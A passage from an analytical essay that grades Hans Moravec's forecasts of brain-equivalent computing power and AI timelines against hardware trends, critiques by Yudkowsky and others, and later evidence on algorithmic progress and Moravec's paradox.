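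Over the longer period, falling prices mattered more. At Moravec's price of $20 million each, enough 1998 supercomputers to train GPT-3 in a year would have cost about $66 billion. Nobody could plausibly have raised that much for AI in 1998. Two decades later, prices had fallen enough for a single company to afford it. Moravec's theory explains why large language models did not appear in 1998, though not why they appeared when almost nobody could afford to train one.

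### If the brain needs more

So far the target has been Moravec's own 10^14. Other estimates differ from it by large factors, which correspond to years of progress at the measured rates. A tenfold increase in speed per dollar takes 8.2 years at the rate Epoch AI found for 2006 to 2021, and 5.8 years at the rate for 2023 to 2025.

The most thorough review of the question is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Like Moravec, Carlsmith asked how much computing power it would take to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. His estimates based on how neurons and synapses work ranged from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought that 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's figure, would more likely than not be enough.

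| Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Who proposed it | Date, at the 2023–2025 rate | Date, at the 2006–2021 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec in 1988; low end of Carlsmith's range | 2017 (actual) | 2017 (actual) |
| 10^14 | Moravec in 1998 | 2025 (actual) | 2025 (actual) |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure | 2030 | 2033 |
| 10^16 | Sandberg | 2036 | 2041 |
| 10^17 | High end of Carlsmith's range | 2042 | 2049 |

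*Dates are for a graphics card costing about $1,000 in 1998 dollars, by 32-bit arithmetic.*

By Carlsmith's central figure, Moravec's forecast for the 2020s narrowly misses. It would hold if less precise arithmetic counted, since NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 at 1.7 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers. But no one knows whether 4 bits are enough to do a brain's work.

Another commentator in 1998, Paul Hughes, argued for raising the target at least a hundredfold because the microtubules in each neuron, part of the cell's internal skeleton, might also compute. That would put the date between 2036 and 2041 at the earliest. The physicist Włodzisław Duch answered that all complex cells have microtubules, even those of single-celled animals, and that standard models already describe the behavior of neurons very well without them. Moravec pointed out that he had started from what the whole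 retina does, which includes whatever happens inside its cells. That is a good reply unless neurons elsewhere in the brain get much more out of their internal machinery than retinal neurons do, and Hughes offered no evidence of that.

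## Whether machine ability followed the hardware, and how critics grade the forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gave the harshest verdict on Moravec's forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a year and a half after GPT-3. He argued that nobody can use measurements of the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive, and used Moravec as the first example of someone who tried and failed. The essay is an invented dialogue, and Yudkowsky wrote Moravec's lines.

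Moravec, as Yudkowsky portrays him, puts the brain at 10^13 operations per second in his 1988 book and expects supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. He concludes that strong AI, a machine with general human intelligence, will arrive at the same time. Yudkowsky accepts the hardware projection and says supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. They reached it sooner, since Moravec himself reported in 2004 that several had already passed it. Strong AI had not arrived by 2010.

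### Why computing power might not settle the date

Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three things, and that Moravec could graph only one of them, computing power, which has a long and fairly smooth record. Knowledge of how minds and algorithms work has no such record, and almost nothing is known about how much computing power a given amount of knowledge would require. As researchers learn more, the power they need falls while the power they can buy rises. They must eventually be able to buy enough, but nobody can graph how the amount they need falls over time.

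Yudkowsky thought the brain was a poor guide to how much computing power a machine mind would need. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel much of what a chip can do in sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one with the same number of operations, but the reverse is not generally possible. Yudkowsky was therefore confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain, which would put the minimum below Moravec's figure.

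The Moravec character in the essay replies that evolution is blind, so engineers with equal computing power should soon do as well. Yudkowsky answers that supercomputers should then be better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. Branwen answered a similar complaint from Jim Gray by saying that nobody was using supercomputers for that kind of work, and the same answer works here.

Yudkowsky also compared computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks matching amounts of computation is just as pointless, because brains and chips use computation differently too. This is a little unfair to the retina extrapolation, which rests on a count of program instructions. That count changes only if someone improves the program, while the energy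 needed to run it changes with each generation of chips. But Moravec had no such program for the parts of the brain that plan and reason.

Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) and judged Moravec's projection of processing power "almost exactly right" and his brain estimate pretty close. The brain estimate was 100 times lower than the 10^15 FLOP/s in a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, but Alexander thought this gap would put the forecast off by only a few years. Moravec's mistake was to infer that a machine with a brain's processing power would have a working mind.

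Alexander illustrated the danger in such forecasts, Cotra's included, with an imaginary Victorian scientist who reasons that the Moon travels through space, so a ship as big as the Moon could too. Ships are doubling in length every 18 years and will reach that size in 2052, so the scientist expects spaceships then. The parody is too harsh on forecasts about neural networks, because OpenAI had shown by 2020 that more training compute reliably lowers a language model's error, whereas making a ship longer doesn't bring it any closer to space.

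Alexander suggested that Cotra would say Moravec went wrong by ignoring the computation needed for training. By 1998 Moravec did allow for training, with a factory computer 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's. But Cotra estimated that training a human-level AI with 2020 methods would require around 10^33 FLOP, which would take the factory computer more than 300 million years.

### What the 1988 book says

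Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay said Moravec had never predicted strong AI for 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, called that reading uncharitable and probably mistaken. The 2010 date likely came from a passage in *Mind Children* where Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's speed before 2010 and a $1,000 machine to do so by 2030. Christiano took Moravec to mean that AI would transform the world sometime between those dates, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, skimmed the book and found no prediction more precise than computing power in 40 years and machine superiority within 50.

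So Moravec did not make the failed forecast that opens Yudkowsky's essay. The argument about the three unknowns still holds, because it would apply equally to a forecast of 2030 or 2040.

Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have updated a failing argument in 1998, after watching ten more years go by. The hardware dates do not support this, since the later book kept the date and raised the target. Moravec's date for machines overtaking people in everything did slip, from about fifty years after 1988 to about fifty years after 1998. That looks like an example of what Yudkowsky calls Platt's law, that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. The law is named for the journalist Charles Platt, who had interviewed Moravec for *Wired*. *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995) gave Moravec's date for robots with human-level intelligence as 2040. Moravec gave 2040 again in *Rise of the Robots*, so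 his dates were steadier than the repeated half century suggests.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, wrote in the same thread that Moravec's methods were looking pretty good for such a hard problem, and that the AI boom was using about as much computing power as Moravec had thought it would need. But Shulman said Moravec had not foreseen the end of Dennard scaling, the long period in which engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without the chip overheating. He also thought AI was "definitely years behind" Moravec's forecasts.

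That judgment was reasonable in 2021 but is now out of date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reported a conversation that November between Kokotajlo and another researcher, Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that a rapid acceleration in AI progress would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20 percent and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Even Erdil's more cautious forecast puts AI roughly on Moravec's schedule, and Kokotajlo's puts it about a decade early.

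### If cheap hardware is only a prerequisite

Branwen also replied in the thread, arguing that Moravec had predicted when the hardware would become cheap but left open how long it would then take to build capable systems. Serious research can start only once researchers can afford the computing power. Deep learning, for example, did not begin as soon as its hardware became available around 2010.

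Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, objected that if Yudkowsky had described the forecast correctly, hardware had passed Moravec's threshold in 2008, yet there was still no human-level AI. Defenders could reply that research needed more time, but some of them also held that researchers find good algorithms soon after the computing power for them appears, which implies a short wait. If the wait can be any length, a date for the hardware is almost no help in predicting when AI will arrive.

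Kosoy's 2008 date was for supercomputers, though, and Branwen's reading counts the wait from when the power becomes cheap. Graphics cards at Moravec's price reached his 1988 target in 2017 and his 1998 target in 2025, so under the 1998 target the wait had not begun when Kosoy wrote.

A claim about a prerequisite can still be proved false if somebody succeeds without it. John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's doctorate, held that a 1960s mainframe running a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) would be enough for human-level intelligence once his research program was complete. That is ten million times less than Moravec's 1988 estimate. According to a Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), Moravec said in a 2026 interview that this disagreement, more than anything else, had driven him to write his books. If McCarthy had been right, a clever enough program could have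 refuted Moravec decades ago. Moravec was right on this point, but that shows only that a mind needs far more than 1 MIPS, which falls well short of showing that it needs 100 million.

In his other writings, Moravec also limited how long machine ability would lag behind the hardware. He expected the hardware in the 2020s and a machine with human intellect by 2040 or 2050, one to three decades later.

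| Claim | What would count against it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys brain-equivalent hardware in the 2020s | No such machine by 2030 | Met in 2025, by a graphics card's peak speed |
| Human-level AI needs vastly more than 1 MIPS | A human-level program on an old mainframe | Nobody has written one |
| AI research waits until hardware is cheap | A rich company buys its way ahead | OpenAI did, with GPT-3 and GPT-4 |
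| Lizard-level robots do housework by 2010 | No such robots by then | Missed |
| A freely moving machine has human intellect by 2040 | No such machine by then | Open |

Without the last date, nothing that happened after 2025 could count against Moravec. One of GPT-5.5 Pro's questions in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* asks whether he would be a failed forecaster or a successful theorist if the 2040 forecast came true twenty years late. Judged by the dates he published, he would have failed as a forecaster.

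### The order in which skills arrived

Moravec's 1998 paper also implied an order in which machines would match human abilities. He imagined a "landscape of human competence" that machines were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The idea behind this, that what is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa, is now known as Moravec's paradox.

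AI did become capable at mathematics before housework. In early December 2026 the LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Robots are well behind. Erdil told Patel to expect AI that can direct a robot to fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) sets its scenario of general-purpose robots in a care home in 2036. Moravec has owned several robot vacuum cleaners, and says his current one is the first to do what he hoped for in the 1980s.

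Moravec placed social interaction too late in the order in which machines would master human skills. Chatbots could hold a fluent conversation in text years before they could solve famous open problems. But machines were already making progress in theorem proving by 1998. Two years earlier, a program had proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for about sixty years. A reader of Moravec's paper would have expected machines to master research mathematics long before small talk.

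The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considers the paradox neither true nor useful, and more a statement of what AI technologists value than a fact about machines, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). The early arrival of machine conversation gives his view some support, but the slow progress of household robots does not.

Moravec's forecast of how AI would be built was less accurate than his landscape. He expected robots to advance from lizard level to human level, gaining perception and movement first and reasoning programs later. Instead, language models learned to reason by training on text, and engineers are now connecting them to robots. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). The best model, OpenAI's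 GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

That is close to the reverse of the plan, but it hardly weakens the hardware forecast, which did not depend on who used the computers or for what. A passage from *Mind Children* that Kokotajlo quoted has also held up well. In it, Moravec wrote that the robots of about 2038 would reason astonishingly better than people but perceive and move only about as well as we do.

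### Better algorithms or more computing power?

If Yudkowsky was right, growing knowledge should explain much of AI's progress. Shulman thought hardware explained more, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the labor going into AI by only a few. Christiano used chess to compare the effects of software and hardware. With a program from about twenty years later, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computing power than the winner, Fritz. With later hardware instead, the team could have won while spending well over 1,000 times less on computing. But software mattered more for reaching the 2015 level of play, because no realistic amount of hardware would get the old programs there.

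Kosoy asked whether a chatbot in the style of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 on a computer of any size. Mark Xu, another commenter, replied that every algorithm makes good use of extra computing power only up to a point, and that new algorithms help mainly by raising that point. Xu would credit most of the gains to hardware. One could just as well credit the algorithm, since the extra hardware would have been useless without it, and no measurement can settle which of the two to credit.

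Later measurements show that algorithms improved faster than Cotra had assumed. Her forecast had them making training about 30 percent more efficient each year. The 2026 review by Astral Codex Ten gives a threefold annual gain, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates about sixfold. For comparison, training compute grew 3.6-fold a year.

| Source of growth | Doublings per year |
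|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Bigger budgets and longer training runs | 1.25 to 1.45 |
| Better algorithms | 1.6 to 2.6 |

Cheaper chips are the only one of these that Moravec graphed, and they supply between about a tenth and a sixth of the total.

The share may be smaller still. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure is about 320 times GPT-3's training compute, but less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year from GPT-4's release, a model released in March 2026 would have used 47 times as much as GPT-4. Cotra's 10^33 is ten million times higher than 10^26.

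Cotra counted a human upbringing as about a billion seconds, which at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second comes to 10^23 operations. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP has still used a thousand times as much. Either brains learn far more efficiently than models, or evolution had already supplied much of what brains would otherwise have to learn. Both explanations support Yudkowsky's view that brains and AIs use computation too differently to compare.

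However, Shulman pointed out that more computing power also lets researchers find better algorithms by running more experiments. Kaplan agrees that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Moravec's "pacing factor" could therefore have set the speed of algorithmic progress too, though it is hard to say by how much. Yudkowsky expected new knowledge to lead researchers to human-level AI by a route that forecasters could not describe in advance, but Alexander, looking back in 2026, found no such shift. The gains had come from improving and enlarging the same family of neural networks.

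### Moravec's own verdict

According to 虎嗅网, Moravec said in the April 2026 interview with *New York* magazine that AI is broadly on the track he forecast and does not have much further to go. He admits to one large mistake, which was expecting engineers to build advanced AI from modules and write each ability into them, rather than use networks that learn their abilities from data.

Moravec did not take modern neural networks seriously in the 1980s, even though Geoffrey Hinton was developing them on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon. The work seemed to him like copying a structure that nobody understood, as if a control tower built out of bamboo would work like a real one. Critics had said much the same about his own plan to match the brain's speed and let intelligence follow. He was astonished when ChatGPT seemed, almost overnight, to pass the Turing test, a test of whether people can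 tell a machine from a human in conversation.

Moravec's opinion that he was on track adds little, since he is grading himself. His admission is more useful because it concerns exactly what Yudkowsky said he could not have known. Moravec had a graph for the computing power but no good idea of what would make it work. He foresaw a role for learning, expecting in 1998 that factory computers would train robots on large sets of examples, but he misjudged how much of the design people would have to write themselves. He did not claim much credit for foresight, and said that sometimes one is simply lucky.
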